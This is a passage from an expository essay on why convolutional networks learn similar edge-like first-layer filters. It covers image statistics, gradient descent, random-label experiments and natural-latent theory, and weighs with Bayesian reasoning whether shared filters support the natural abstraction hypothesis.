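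Untrained networks have a roughly flat profile. After training, sensitivity is low for the most gradual changes and the finest detail and peaks in between. Chowers and Weiss found this pattern in VGG11 and ResNet18, two standard convolutional designs. They used small photographs from 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and photographs of celebrities' faces (CelebA). The table gives the correlations between profiles. Every row uses only VGG11 except the one that compares it with ResNet18.

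| Comparison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Trained and untrained | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Agreement between designs is clearly weaker than agreement between copies of one design. A correlation of 0.80 means that one profile accounts for about 64% of the variance in the other. High correlations are also fairly easy to get, because any two smooth humps that peak in roughly the same place will correlate strongly. Still, untrained networks show no such agreement, and standard models trained on ImageNet also had similar profiles to one another.

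The trained networks have a similar mixture of filter scales. In sparse coding and ICA, that mixture depended on how the experimenter prepared the images, so the similarity needs a separate explanation.

### Whether recognition needs these filters

The obvious explanation is that the hump helps with recognising objects. Very fine detail is often noise, and very gradual changes in brightness often come from the lighting, so a good recogniser might concentrate on intermediate frequencies. Human vision is also most sensitive to these. If this is right, training produces the hump because the hump lowers the error.

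Chowers and Weiss tested this by freezing the first layer at its random starting weights and training only the layers above it, in VGG networks of several depths on CIFAR-10. In the deep networks, accuracy and loss were almost the same as with a trained first layer, on both the training images and new ones, apparently because the later layers compensate. Selecting only for low error would therefore not favor the hump.

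This result may not extend to every network. The first layer of these VGG networks has 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers, so even random filters pass on nearly all the information in the patch. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters for patches of 363 numbers, so random filters would discard a lot of information that later layers could not recover.

In *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019), Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues made the opposite change by building Gabor filters into up to three of the earliest layers of several networks. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed high, and the networks became harder to fool with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors. So Gabor filters may well be useful for resisting these attacks, but ordinary training does not reward that robustness.

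The random-label test is stronger evidence against the recognition explanation. Chowers and Weiss assigned the training images random labels, which a large network can still fit by memorising the images. Because these labels don't correspond to real categories, no set of filters should be especially good for recognising them. Yet the profiles correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those of networks trained on the true labels. On all three datasets, this correlation was higher than the one between VGG11 and ResNet18.

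### A formula for the profile

If the labels do not produce the hump, the images and the training algorithm are the most likely causes. To see how they could produce it, Chowers and Weiss analysed a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has one layer of filters, does not set negative responses to zero, and outputs the sum of the filters' responses, averaged over the image. Gradient descent trains it to minimise the squared error.

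Because everything in this network is linear, its output depends only on the average patch in the image and the average filter. Gradient descent then treats each principal component separately. Let aᵢ(t) be the strength of component i in the average filter after t steps. Up to constant factors, it follows the rule

aᵢ(t) = (1 − ηλᵢ²) aᵢ(t − 1) + ηbᵢ

where η is the learning rate, λᵢ² is the variance of the patches along component i, and bᵢ is the covariance between that component and the labels in the training set. Starting from zero, this adds up to a geometric series:

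aᵢ(t) = [1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ] bᵢ / λᵢ²

The labels enter only through bᵢ. Chowers and Weiss assume that the labels have no real correlation with any single component, which would make bᵢ zero in an infinite training set. In a finite one, chance correlations remain. Even with random labels, the images labelled 1 will be very slightly brighter on the left, say, than the rest. The typical size of such an accident is proportional to λᵢ, since components that vary more produce bigger accidents. Putting λᵢ in place of bᵢ gives

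eᵢ ∝ [1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ] / λᵢ

which contains nothing about the labels. It depends only on the patch variances, the learning rate and the number of steps.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and three components, representing gradual changes, intermediate detail and fine detail, have variances of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001. The table shows the layer's sensitivity to each component relative to the first.

| Training steps | Variance 1 | Variance 0.01 | Variance 0.0001 |
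|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| No limit | 1 | 10 | 100 |

After one step, sensitivity is proportional to λᵢ, so the layer responds mostly to gradual changes. Gradient descent fits high-variance components quickly, and their sensitivity settles at a level proportional to 1/λᵢ, which is whitening. Low-variance components take much longer. After 1,000 steps, the intermediate component has almost reached its final level and the fine one is about 5% of the way there, so sensitivity peaks at intermediate detail. The peak is at a variance of about 1.26/(ηt), or 0.0025 here. With unlimited training, it would move to the finest detail.

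Atick and Redlich had to add noise suppression to whitening to stop it from amplifying fine detail. Stopping the training has much the same effect in the linear network. Image statistics can therefore produce a partly whitened first layer in a network trained only to fit its labels.

The theory assumes that different patches of one image are uncorrelated, but Chowers and Weiss measured correlations above 0.5 between raw colour values 10 pixels apart. The assumption that class labels are uncorrelated with components held up better, since those correlations were close to zero in CIFAR-10 and in a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The proof also assumes that the chance correlations settle at their average size in a large training set, but their spread shrinks at the same rate as their average. The profile of a network with a single output should therefore scatter around the formula by roughly three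 quarters of the formula's value. Having many output classes would probably reduce the scatter.

### The formula and real networks

Chowers and Weiss fitted the formula to real, nonlinear networks by fixing the learning rate and searching for the number of steps that matched best. The average correlation was 0.90 for five ImageNet models, 0.94 for VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA, compared with 0.10 for random starting weights. The fitted number of steps is not the number the network trained for, so the search could shift the formula's peak to some extent but could not otherwise adjust its shape.

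They also checked directly for whitening. In the learned layers, the correlation between responses 10 pixels apart was around 0.2. Random filters left it almost as high as in the raw image, and perfect whitening would have brought it to zero.

The most convincing evidence comes from interventions. In one, Chowers and Weiss multiplied the strength of a single component by a constant in every patch of every image, without changing the labels. The learned profile changed as the formula predicted for the new variance, whether the labels were true or random.

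In another experiment, the researchers made the labels depend on the patches. They sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how much energy they had along a single component, divided them into ten equal groups, and used the group number as the label. When they used the fifteenth of the 27 components, the correlation between the network's profile and that of a network trained on random labels fell to around zero. So the task can shape the first layer if the labels depend on simple patterns of light. Labels such as "dog" and "truck" apparently depend on these patterns too little to have much effect.

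### What the energy profile cannot see

The energy profile doesn't depend on the scale or order of the filters, which is sensible, but it also doesn't depend on any rotation among them, which whitening doesn't determine. In the two-pixel example, one whitening layer consisted of a scaled sum and a scaled difference, and another consisted of two sharpened single pixels. Both have the same energy profile, with a typical response of about 0.51 to the sum component and 2.24 to the difference component. Likewise, banks of Gabor filters, waves that fill the patch and structureless noise can all have the same profile. A correlation of 0.99 therefore doesn't show that two networks have matching filters, or that either has edge filters.

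The linear theory can't explain why real first layers contain dozens of different filters. In the linear network, every filter receives exactly the same update at every step, so filters that start out tiny all end up as near copies of one another. The variety in real networks must come from something the linear network lacks.

Higher-order statistics probably determine the rotation of the filters, as they do in ICA. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) reports that ICA gives filters similar to those in the first layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. It also tracks the kurtosis of first-layer responses in three networks during training and finds further similarities to ICA. Kurtosis changes when the filters rotate, so it can distinguish rotations that the energy profile can't.

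### Matching individual units

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks with nearly the same design as AlexNet on ImageNet, each from different random starting weights. The networks' accuracies were similar, from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers recorded every unit's responses to ImageNet's validation images and correlated them with the responses of every unit in the same layer of another network.

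Many of the 96 first-layer units had an almost perfect counterpart, but for others the best match had a correlation of only about 0.3. The share of units with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes. Measuring similarity by mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave much the same pairs.

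Unit-by-unit matching is sensitive to phase and position, which the energy profile does not capture. A bar filter and an edge filter with the same angle, wavelength and position differ in phase, so their responses are nearly uncorrelated. A shift of a few pixels also lowers the correlation. Some of the unmatched 17% may therefore be ordinary members of the shared family whose exact phase or position did not occur in the other network.

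Li and colleagues also tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units was enough, with a prediction error of 0.235 compared with 0.170 without the penalty. One group of related units from both networks responded to diagonal edges at 135 degrees, and other groups contained colour blobs. Networks therefore seem to share small groups of related filters, while the exact filters within each group differ.

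This is more agreement than whitening predicts. If the first layers were arbitrary rotations of one another, predicting one unit would normally take a large share of the other network's units. Only a handful are needed, which suggests that training determines most of the rotation, as sparse coding and ICA predict.

The most active edge filter was horizontal in two of the four networks and vertical in the other two. In one network, the two most active filters responded to plain black or light blue, but two of the others had no such filter among their eight most active. In all four, filters for gradual changes were far more active than filters for fine detail, which Li and colleagues attribute to the 1/f spectrum of photographs.

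### Images that are not photographs

If photographs cause the filters, networks trained on other images should learn different ones, unless those images share the relevant statistics. *Pre-training without Natural Images* (2021) trained a ResNet-50 on computer-generated fractals. Its first-layer filters looked clearly different from those of networks trained on ImageNet or Places365, with or without human labels. The data explanation predicts this difference, although the filters were compared by eye. The fractal-trained network was still a useful starting point for learning to classify photographs.

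In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) studied contrastive learning. In this method, a network learns without labels to give similar outputs for two altered versions of one image, such as two different crops, and dissimilar outputs for different images. They proved that for simple alterations, and for any images whose statistics are the same everywhere, the best first layer for a certain simple network consists of sinusoids, waves that fill the whole patch. The rest of the network partly whitens the result. Which waves the network uses, and how strongly, depends only on the images' power spectrum.

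They then trained such networks, with 256 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and six synthetic datasets, including fractal noise, which looks like clouds and has no edges, and "dead leaves", pictures of overlapping simple shapes. When the alteration was random cropping, the filters became sinusoids on every dataset. Later recognition of CIFAR-10 images was best when the training images had a similar power spectrum, and most of the gain over random weights came from partial whitening.

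This supports image statistics as a cause, but it counts against the claim that almost any system trained on photographs would learn edge filters. These networks learned the same waves from photographs as from clouds. Localised filters appeared only when Torralba and Weiss used the stronger alterations now common in training, which change the size and proportions of the crop and distort the colours nonlinearly. They suggest that localised filters make it easier to give similar outputs for heavily altered copies of an image. On this account, edge filters need both suitable images and a training objective that makes small filters useful.

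However, some evidence suggests that the filters do not need photographs. *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) attributes them to the convolutional architecture, and cites Ralph Linsker's 1986 work, in which networks developed oriented filters from random noise. But Linsker used a different learning rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. Units that average overlapping patches of noise also respond similarly, so the architecture can create the similarity between neighbours that photographs already have.

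*Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) trained networks on brain scans for three tasks. One was to tell men's scans from women's, and the other two used artificial lesions. In all three, the images that most strongly activated the first layer were zebra-like stripes. This shows that the cause is not limited to photographs. It does not show that image statistics are irrelevant, because brain scans also have smooth regions with boundaries between them.

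### Common features come first

Chowers and Weiss's formula implies that gradient descent learns the strongest regularities first. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a broader version of this idea in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*. People notice small changes of angle more easily near the horizontal and vertical than near the diagonals, and edges at those angles are also the most common in their surroundings. Efficient coding explains this pattern as a sensible use of limited capacity. Benjamin and colleagues asked whether networks without any such limit would show the same pattern.

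Researchers measured how much each layer's activity changed when a Gabor pattern rotated slightly. After training on ImageNet, VGG16, ResNet18 and a vision transformer, a design that makes little use of convolution, were all most sensitive near the horizontal and vertical. Networks with random weights did not show this pattern, and shuffling the trained weights removed it.

Benjamin and colleagues then trained networks on a copy of ImageNet with every picture rotated by 45 degrees. Sensitivity to diagonals rose and sensitivity to horizontal and vertical fell, as expected if the training images cause the preference. But some of the preference for horizontal and vertical remained. They traced this to the rectangular grid on which some networks pool neighbouring responses, so part of the effect comes from architecture. Colour gave a cleaner test because a pixel grid does not favour any hue.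 A ResNet18 was most sensitive to the hues most common in ImageNet, and when they shifted all hues by 90 degrees, its sensitivity shifted too.

To explain this, they analysed linear networks that learn to reproduce image patches. Nothing prevents these networks from reaching the perfect solution, which treats all components equally, but gradient descent learns high-variance components sooner, so at any finite time the network is more sensitive to them. In Chowers and Weiss's classifier, by contrast, long training makes the network *less* sensitive to high-variance components than to the rest. The two results are compatible because the training rule determines the order in which the network learns the components, while the task determines its final sensitivity to each one.

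A common feature may also be more useful, since it provides more examples to learn from. Benjamin and colleagues separated frequency from usefulness in a small network that classified the angle of stripes. They added noise to the labels of common angles until every angle carried the same total information about the labels. The network still became more sensitive to the common angles.

They also found that a network does not learn a feature that has no information about the labels, even if the feature is frequent. This is consistent with the random-label result, because any feature correlates slightly by chance with random labels on a finite set of images, and a network that memorises its training set uses those correlations.

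### Which causes the tests support

The role of the training data has the best support. Changing the hues in the training images, the angles, or the strength of one component shifted what networks learned in the expected direction. There is no comparable evidence that the first layer depends on the objects in the images.

Architecture affects which filters a network learns more than the sceptic's simplest explanation allows. Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, put a layer with a single 11 by 11 filter at the front of a network and trained it on grey CIFAR-10 images. The filter became a round spot with an opposing surround, which correlated at 93.67% with a standard model of cells on the route from the eye to the cortex. The next layer, with 64 filters, learned Gabor-like ones. Both layers learned from the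 same photographs, and their position and number of filters determined which kind each learned.

First layers do not always learn Gabor filters. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) describes these filters as known to appear in a wide range of settings, but in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), the first layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 had colour-contrast patches without clear orientation. The filters' average score for resemblance to Gabor filters was 1.99 after ordinary training and 1.73 with random weights, and scores varied by about 0.5 among the filters within each network. Networks trained with three other learning rules had scores between these averages or level with random weights.

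That experiment is too small to show whether the training rule matters. Gradient descent explains why the hump lies at intermediate frequencies, because another method that fitted the labels equally well would not necessarily put it there. The training rule seems less important for the edge shapes, since sparse coding and ICA produce them by different procedures.

The tests largely rule out the explanation that networks share first-layer sensitivities because those sensitivities are needed to recognise objects. The task still has some influence. Labels that depend on pixel patterns change the energy profile, and the alterations used in contrastive learning help determine whether filters are localised. The random-label test relies on the energy profile, so it has not shown that networks with meaningless labels learn the same edge *shapes*. How waves line up within a few pixels remains unexplained,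 but this gap could support the inference from filters to concepts only if the explanation involved objects.

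## How much shared filters should change one's mind

Image statistics and gradient descent account for most of what first layers have in common. The natural abstraction hypothesis also predicts shared filters, but how strongly they support it depends on which other explanations predict them too, just as a wet pavement is good evidence for rain over a dry night but doesn't help anyone decide between rain and a street-cleaning lorry.

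Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis over the second by 10, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the observation is.

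### Three hypotheses about features

Suppose there are three possibilities. These hypotheses and their probabilities are only an illustration and come from no published study.

- **A:** Features are arbitrary. What a network learns depends mostly on its random starting weights and other accidents of training.
- **B:** The training data fix low-level features, such as edge filters, but not high-level ones, such as a dog detector.
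- **C:** The training data fix both.

"Fix" here means that separate networks trained on similar data learn roughly the same features. Someone might start by giving A a probability of 0.3, B 0.4 and C 0.3. If A is true, shared filters are unlikely but still possible because engineers copy one another's designs, so their probability might be 0.1. If B or C is true, the data fix the filters and sharing is nearly certain, say 0.95. The remaining 0.05 allows for cases like the small networks whose first layers learned colour patches without clear orientation.

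| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of shared filters | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.380 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.41 |

The products add up to 0.695, and dividing each one by this total gives the last column.

The probability of C rose from 0.30 to 0.41 only because the probability of A fell. B rose by the same factor, about 1.37, so the ratio of C to B is still 0.75, and the filters give no reason to favor shared high-level features over B. Even if the filters had ruled A out completely, C could not have risen above 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

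The natural abstraction hypothesis is stronger than C because it adds that the shared features are the ones humans use and that very different minds would learn them too. If the full hypothesis implies C, this person should give it a probability of at most 0.41.

The factor of 1.37 depends on A's prior probability, not on how B and C split the rest. Someone who found the continuity argument in *Zoom In* persuasive might start with 0.07 for B and 0.63 for C, and would end up with 0.86 for C. That is high mostly because they already believed that networks which agree on edges will also agree on dogs, and the shared filters do not test that belief.

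### What would change the result

The table below repeats the calculation for readers with different starting points. Each cell lists the values for A, B and C in that order.

| Reader | Before | Probability of shared filters | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.10, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.04, 0.55, 0.41 |
| Expects arbitrary features | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.35 |
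| Already knows the derivation from image statistics | 0.05, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.10, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.01, 0.52, 0.47 |
| Thinks C predicts the filters better than B does | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.06, 0.39, 0.55 |
| Thinks C predicts closer agreement than networks show | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.10, 0.95, 0.50 | 0.05, 0.68, 0.27 |

A reader who expects networks to learn arbitrary features should be impressed by shared filters, since they more than triple the probability of C. But they raise the probability of B by the same factor, so this reader learns that data matter but not how far up the network they matter.

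The third reader's view should barely change. Olshausen and Field published their sparse-coding result sixteen years before AlexNet, and Hubel and Wiesel had described simple cells decades before that. Anyone who knew this work had little left to learn from AlexNet's first layer. Setting the starting probabilities with edge detectors in mind and then treating those edge detectors as new evidence would wrongly count the same evidence twice.

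The inference from filters to concepts needs an observation that favours C over B, and only the fourth reader has one. With these starting values, C overtakes B once the likelihood ratio exceeds 4/3, so the probability of shared filters under B would have to be below about 0.71. That is hard to justify when B is *defined* as the hypothesis that the data fix features of this kind. Networks that learned from random labels had nearly the same first-layer sensitivities, so at least that part of the agreement does not depend on learning objects. This weakens the argument that networks converge on edges because they are converging on objects and need those edges to recognise them.

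The fifth reader thinks that if the world fixed features at every level, separate networks would agree filter by filter. But Li and colleagues found no good counterpart for 17% of first-layer units, and the most active edge filter was horizontal in some networks and vertical in others. This reader should become less confident in C. A defender of C will answer that only the family of filters is natural and that C never implied more. That's fair, but then B and C predict the same degree of agreement, and the ratio returns to 1.

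Adding more networks doesn't help much either. Suppose each network with edge filters favoured C over B by a likelihood ratio of 1.05. Multiplying the ratios for twenty networks gives 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, but this is valid only if the networks are independent evidence under each hypothesis. Twenty networks trained on ImageNet share their training images and much of their design, so they are closer to one observation repeated twenty times.

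A fourth possibility, D, is that the data determine high-level features but leave low-level ones arbitrary. For example, a bat and a person might both have something like a concept of a tree, although the bat finds trees by their echoes. The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns shared summaries of the world and doesn't require shared filters, so it is compatible with D as well as C. Suppose A, B, C and D start with probabilities of 0.25, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15, and that shared filters are as unlikely under D as under A. Finding shared filters then raises the combined probability of C and D from 0.40 to 0.41, because D loses nearly as much as C gains.

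### Is efficient coding a case of natural abstraction?

The calculation treats B as a rival to the natural abstraction hypothesis, and a defender can object to that. Simoncelli and Olshausen say that a sensory system is shaped by its tasks, the limits of its neurons and its environment. Efficient coding explains edge detectors mainly by the environment, whose regularities lead separate learners to the same economical description. The natural abstraction hypothesis describes this kind of process. On this view, the sceptic's explanation of the filters is a detailed account of the first case of natural abstraction.

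The biological evidence fits this reply well. Simoncelli and Olshausen describe a 1981 study by Simon Laughlin, who measured the contrasts in a fly's surroundings and the response of a cell in its visual system. The cell's response curve was close to the one that would use all its response levels equally often, given those contrasts. In a 1996 study of anaesthetised cats, Yang Dan and colleagues recorded from the cells that relay signals from the eye to the cortex. When the cats saw natural films, the cells' output had a nearly flat spectrum, as whitening predicts. When they saw white noise, which already has a flat spectrum, the output grew with frequency. So the cells whiten only input with the statistics of natural scenes. The environment seems to have shaped the code in both flies and cats, even though they are very different animals.

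Objects may also explain why photographs have a 1/f² power spectrum. The cause is debated, but Simoncelli and Olshausen cite work by Daniel Ruderman and by Ann Lee and David Mumford that traces it to the sizes and distances of the objects in a scene. If that work is right, even the correlation between neighbouring pixels reflects a world made of separate objects. A reader commenting on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argued similarly that different animals evolved wings because physical laws restrict how anything can fly, so it makes little sense to contrast convergence with the structure of the world.

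This reply is right that B and C rely on the same kind of cause, but a learner can adapt to statistics that objects produced without representing the objects. In Torralba and Weiss's experiments on contrastive learning, networks learned patch-filling waves whether they were trained on photographs or on cloud-like noise, which contained no objects. The reply therefore works only if edges are natural abstractions in roughly the sense that *tree* is supposed to be. Wentworth's later work offers a precise test of whether they are.

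### Two conditions for a natural latent

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one mind can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains what they see with their own hidden variables, or latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew Bob's could work out hers. Bob may use any latent that fully explains the relation between X₁ and X₂.

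Wentworth and Lorell show that Alice can have this guarantee if and only if her latent Λ meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell define a natural latent as one that meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. The bias of a die mediates between many rolls, because once you know the bias, one roll gives no information about the next. The colour of a bike is redundant across small patches of a photograph, because you can find it from any one patch. Temperature meets both conditions for separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium, because each chunk gives the same reading and, given that reading, the chunks' detailed states are unrelated.

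They prove the result with diagrams, and *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives a shorter algebraic proof of the main step. In the exact case, redundancy means that Alice's latent equals some function of X₁ and also some function of X₂. By assumption, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so these two functions are too. But the functions are always equal, and a quantity that is independent of itself can take only one value, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

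The converse also has a short proof. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. So if Alice's latent must be a function of whatever latent Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is redundancy.

Real cases are approximate, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits. In their worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with the same coin. The bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The two results nearly always agree, and knowing one leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other, which is the redundancy error. The theorem's error bound is twice the redundancy error plus the mediation error, which is zero here, so the coin's bias determines the majority result to within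 about 0.12 bits.

### An edge in sixteen pixels

Wentworth and Lorell don't apply their conditions to edges, so the following test extends their work. The test uses a patch of 4 by 4 pixels with a vertical edge down the middle. The latent is the edge's polarity, meaning which half is light, and both polarities are equally likely. Each pixel's brightness is d above the mean in the light half and d below it in the dark half, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of d.

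A single pixel is then a poor guide to polarity, since it is on the expected side of the mean about 84% of the time. Averaging the eight pixels in one half divides the noise's standard deviation by √8, or about 2.83. The average is on the wrong side of the mean only if the averaged noise reaches 2.83 of its own standard deviations in the wrong direction. This happens about 0.23% of the time, so either half alone gives the correct polarity about 99.8% of the time.

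Mediation holds exactly, because once the polarity is known, only independent noise remains. Redundancy nearly holds, because seeing one half leaves, on average, about 0.01 bits of uncertainty out of the polarity's 1 bit. By the bound from the coin example, any latent that explains the relation between the two halves must leave at most about 0.02 bits of uncertainty about the polarity. By this test, the polarity is very close to a natural latent.

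The division into halves matters because, if the sixteen pixels were separate parts, each would leave about 0.51 bits of uncertainty about the polarity, which would then fail the redundancy condition badly. Wentworth and Lorell likewise recommend treating 1,000 die rolls as two batches of 500, because large chunks give much better error bounds than single rolls.

The remaining error comes from noise. In a comment on *Natural Latents The Math*, an earlier post about the same conditions, one contributor explains that an exact natural latent over parts that aren't independent requires some combinations of observations to have zero probability. For example, if one chunk of gas is at 10°C, another can't be at 20°C. In the patch, the two halves imply opposite polarities about once in 200 cases, so the latent is only approximate.

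So the reply has some merit, because in this idealised patch an edge passes a formal test that Wentworth and Lorell developed to identify concepts that different minds can share.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that anyone looking at one half already knows the mean brightness of the whole patch, which they wouldn't in a photograph. A bright half could be the dark side of an edge in an even brighter area. If mean brightness varies between patches with a standard deviation of d, one half alone gives the correct polarity only about 83% of the time. In the earlier two-pixel example, where neighbouring pixels had a correlation of 0.9, the shared brightness varied about 4.4 times as much as each pixel's offset from it. At that ratio, the figure falls to 59%, which is not much better than guessing.

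Splitting the patch into top and bottom halves instead restores redundancy, because each half then contains both light and dark pixels and so shows the contrast. Either half again gives the correct polarity about 99.8% of the time, whatever the overall brightness. But the halves now also share their brightness, so polarity alone no longer makes them independent. A latent that mediates between them must contain both polarity and local brightness.

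Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents already agree on how to divide the world into parts. A contributor to the discussion of *Natural Latents The Math* expects locality in space and time to determine most of that division. Locality does not decide between the two cuts here, because both divide the patch into equally compact pieces, yet the polarity passes the redundancy test for only one of them.

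Real filter outputs also fail the mediation test between neighbouring places. Linear filters can remove the correlation between two outputs but not the dependence between their magnitudes. For example, suppose the local contrast z is either 0.5 or 2 with equal probability, and two filters give r₁ = z·g₁ and r₂ = z·g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are independent standard Gaussians. The outputs are uncorrelated. But if r₁ is close to 0, the contrast is probably low and the standard deviation of r₂ is about 1. If r₁ is above 3, the contrast is almost certainly high and the standard deviation of r₂ is about 2. The outputs are independent given z, but one output gives only partial information about z.

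In this model the mediator is contrast, which has no orientation. This fits the finding by Eichhorn and colleagues that a model of photographs based only on a patch's overall contrast easily outperformed one based on edge filters. Local brightness and contrast are better candidates than oriented edges for what neighbouring parts of a photograph share.

Extended contours are another source of the dependence. Simoncelli and Olshausen describe work by Wilson Geisler and colleagues, who measured which orientations occur near one another in natural images and used this to predict how well people detect contours. Mariano Sigman and colleagues found that nearby edges tend to lie along a common circle, as the pieces of a smooth curve would. This evidence is more encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because something that links several edges would be a better mediator than any single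 edge. But a contour is still a pattern of light, which a shadow can produce as easily as an object can.

Another difficulty is that an edge mostly gives information about its immediate surroundings. Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes abstraction as summarising the information in a chunk of the world that is relevant "far away". The temperature of a gas meets this description because it is the same throughout the box. Suppose that a contour has a 90% chance of keeping its polarity from one patch to the next, and that otherwise the polarity is random. After 20 patches the correlation is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Polarity can even reverse along the outline of a single object. A grey dog standing half in front of a white wall and half in front of a dark sofa is the same colour all over, but the polarity of its outline changes where the background does.

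Networks could also represent the same polarity with different filters. The polarity is a fact about the scene, or at least about the patch, and a filter is a list of weights that gives one way to read that fact from the pixels. Many other lists would work equally well. In the example, the plain average of eight pixels works, and it looks nothing like a Gabor filter. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't even require filters. Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent, which here means storing half the patch as raw pixels. He satisfies every condition, and anyone with his latent can work out the polarity almost perfectly. The theorem therefore concerns the information two agents share, whereas the observation is that networks share the *form* in which they hold it.

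The networks also don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob each have a model of the world that assigns probabilities to what they see, and that the two models agree. An image classifier only has to produce a label, and has no such model of its input. Wentworth and Lorell do suggest why other kinds of learner might use natural latents. The natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how two parts are related, so a system that predicts one part from another through a narrow channel will tend to represent it. They argue for this intuitively and don't prove it. The first layer of a VGG network is also not a narrow channel, since it has 64 filters for 27 input numbers.

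Efficient coding and abstraction probably differ most deeply in how much information they keep. An abstraction discards most of the information it starts from, whereas Bell and Sejnowski's 144 filters lose none, since a computer can recover all 144 pixels exactly from their outputs. The filters describe the patch in other terms without summarising it. A sparse code is closer to a summary, because a later stage can ignore the many units near zero, but it is still meant to reconstruct the picture. Simoncelli and Olshausen note that many researchers assume the earliest stages of vision should preserve as much information as possible, and they take the success of efficient coding in the eye and the primary visual cortex as support for this. They argue that a fuller theory would have to include how harmful errors are and how valuable different behaviours are to explain what a system should keep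 and what it should ignore.

To have the concept of a dog, a mind must treat a wet black spaniel and a dry white poodle as alike and ignore nearly every pixel-level difference between them. Efficient coding is a theory of how to keep all the information efficiently, so it gives no reason to expect different minds to ignore the same things. They may well do so, because the world could make some summaries far more useful than others for almost any purpose. But this would be a separate regularity, and efficient coding's success in explaining first-layer filters is weak evidence for it.

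*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a compatible view of natural latents in general, treating them as one important source of convergence when the world supplies stable mediators. It leaves open which abstractions particular learners will use and how well those abstractions survive changes in architecture or training. The edge example supports this caution, since merely cutting the patch in a different direction changed which variable qualified as a natural latent.

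The defender's reply affects the starting probabilities of B and C. Someone who finds it convincing might begin with 0.2 for B and 0.5 for C, and would then end up with 0.68 for C. This is a legitimate way to reach a high probability, as long as they credit the argument about mechanism for it and not the filters. The limits above suggest that the argument should shift the starting probabilities only modestly. The ratio between C and B will then stay the same until someone finds an observation that the two hypotheses predict differently, such as a feature that recurs across networks although the pixel statistics gave no reason to expect it.

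## Shared early features that were not predicted

Two kinds of feature in the layers just above the first look like better evidence than edge filters, because researchers did not derive them from photographs before finding them in networks. The group that wrote *Zoom In* found both while examining the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, unit by unit. Curve detectors respond to arcs, and high-low frequency detectors respond to boundaries between fine and coarse detail. The two kinds differ a good deal in how surprising they are.

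### Curve detectors

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in the layer mixed3b. Each one responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels and a particular orientation, and together they cover the full range of orientations. When the researchers rotated a picture that excited one detector, that detector's response faded and the next one's rose. Drawn arcs on various backgrounds also excited the detectors, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect.

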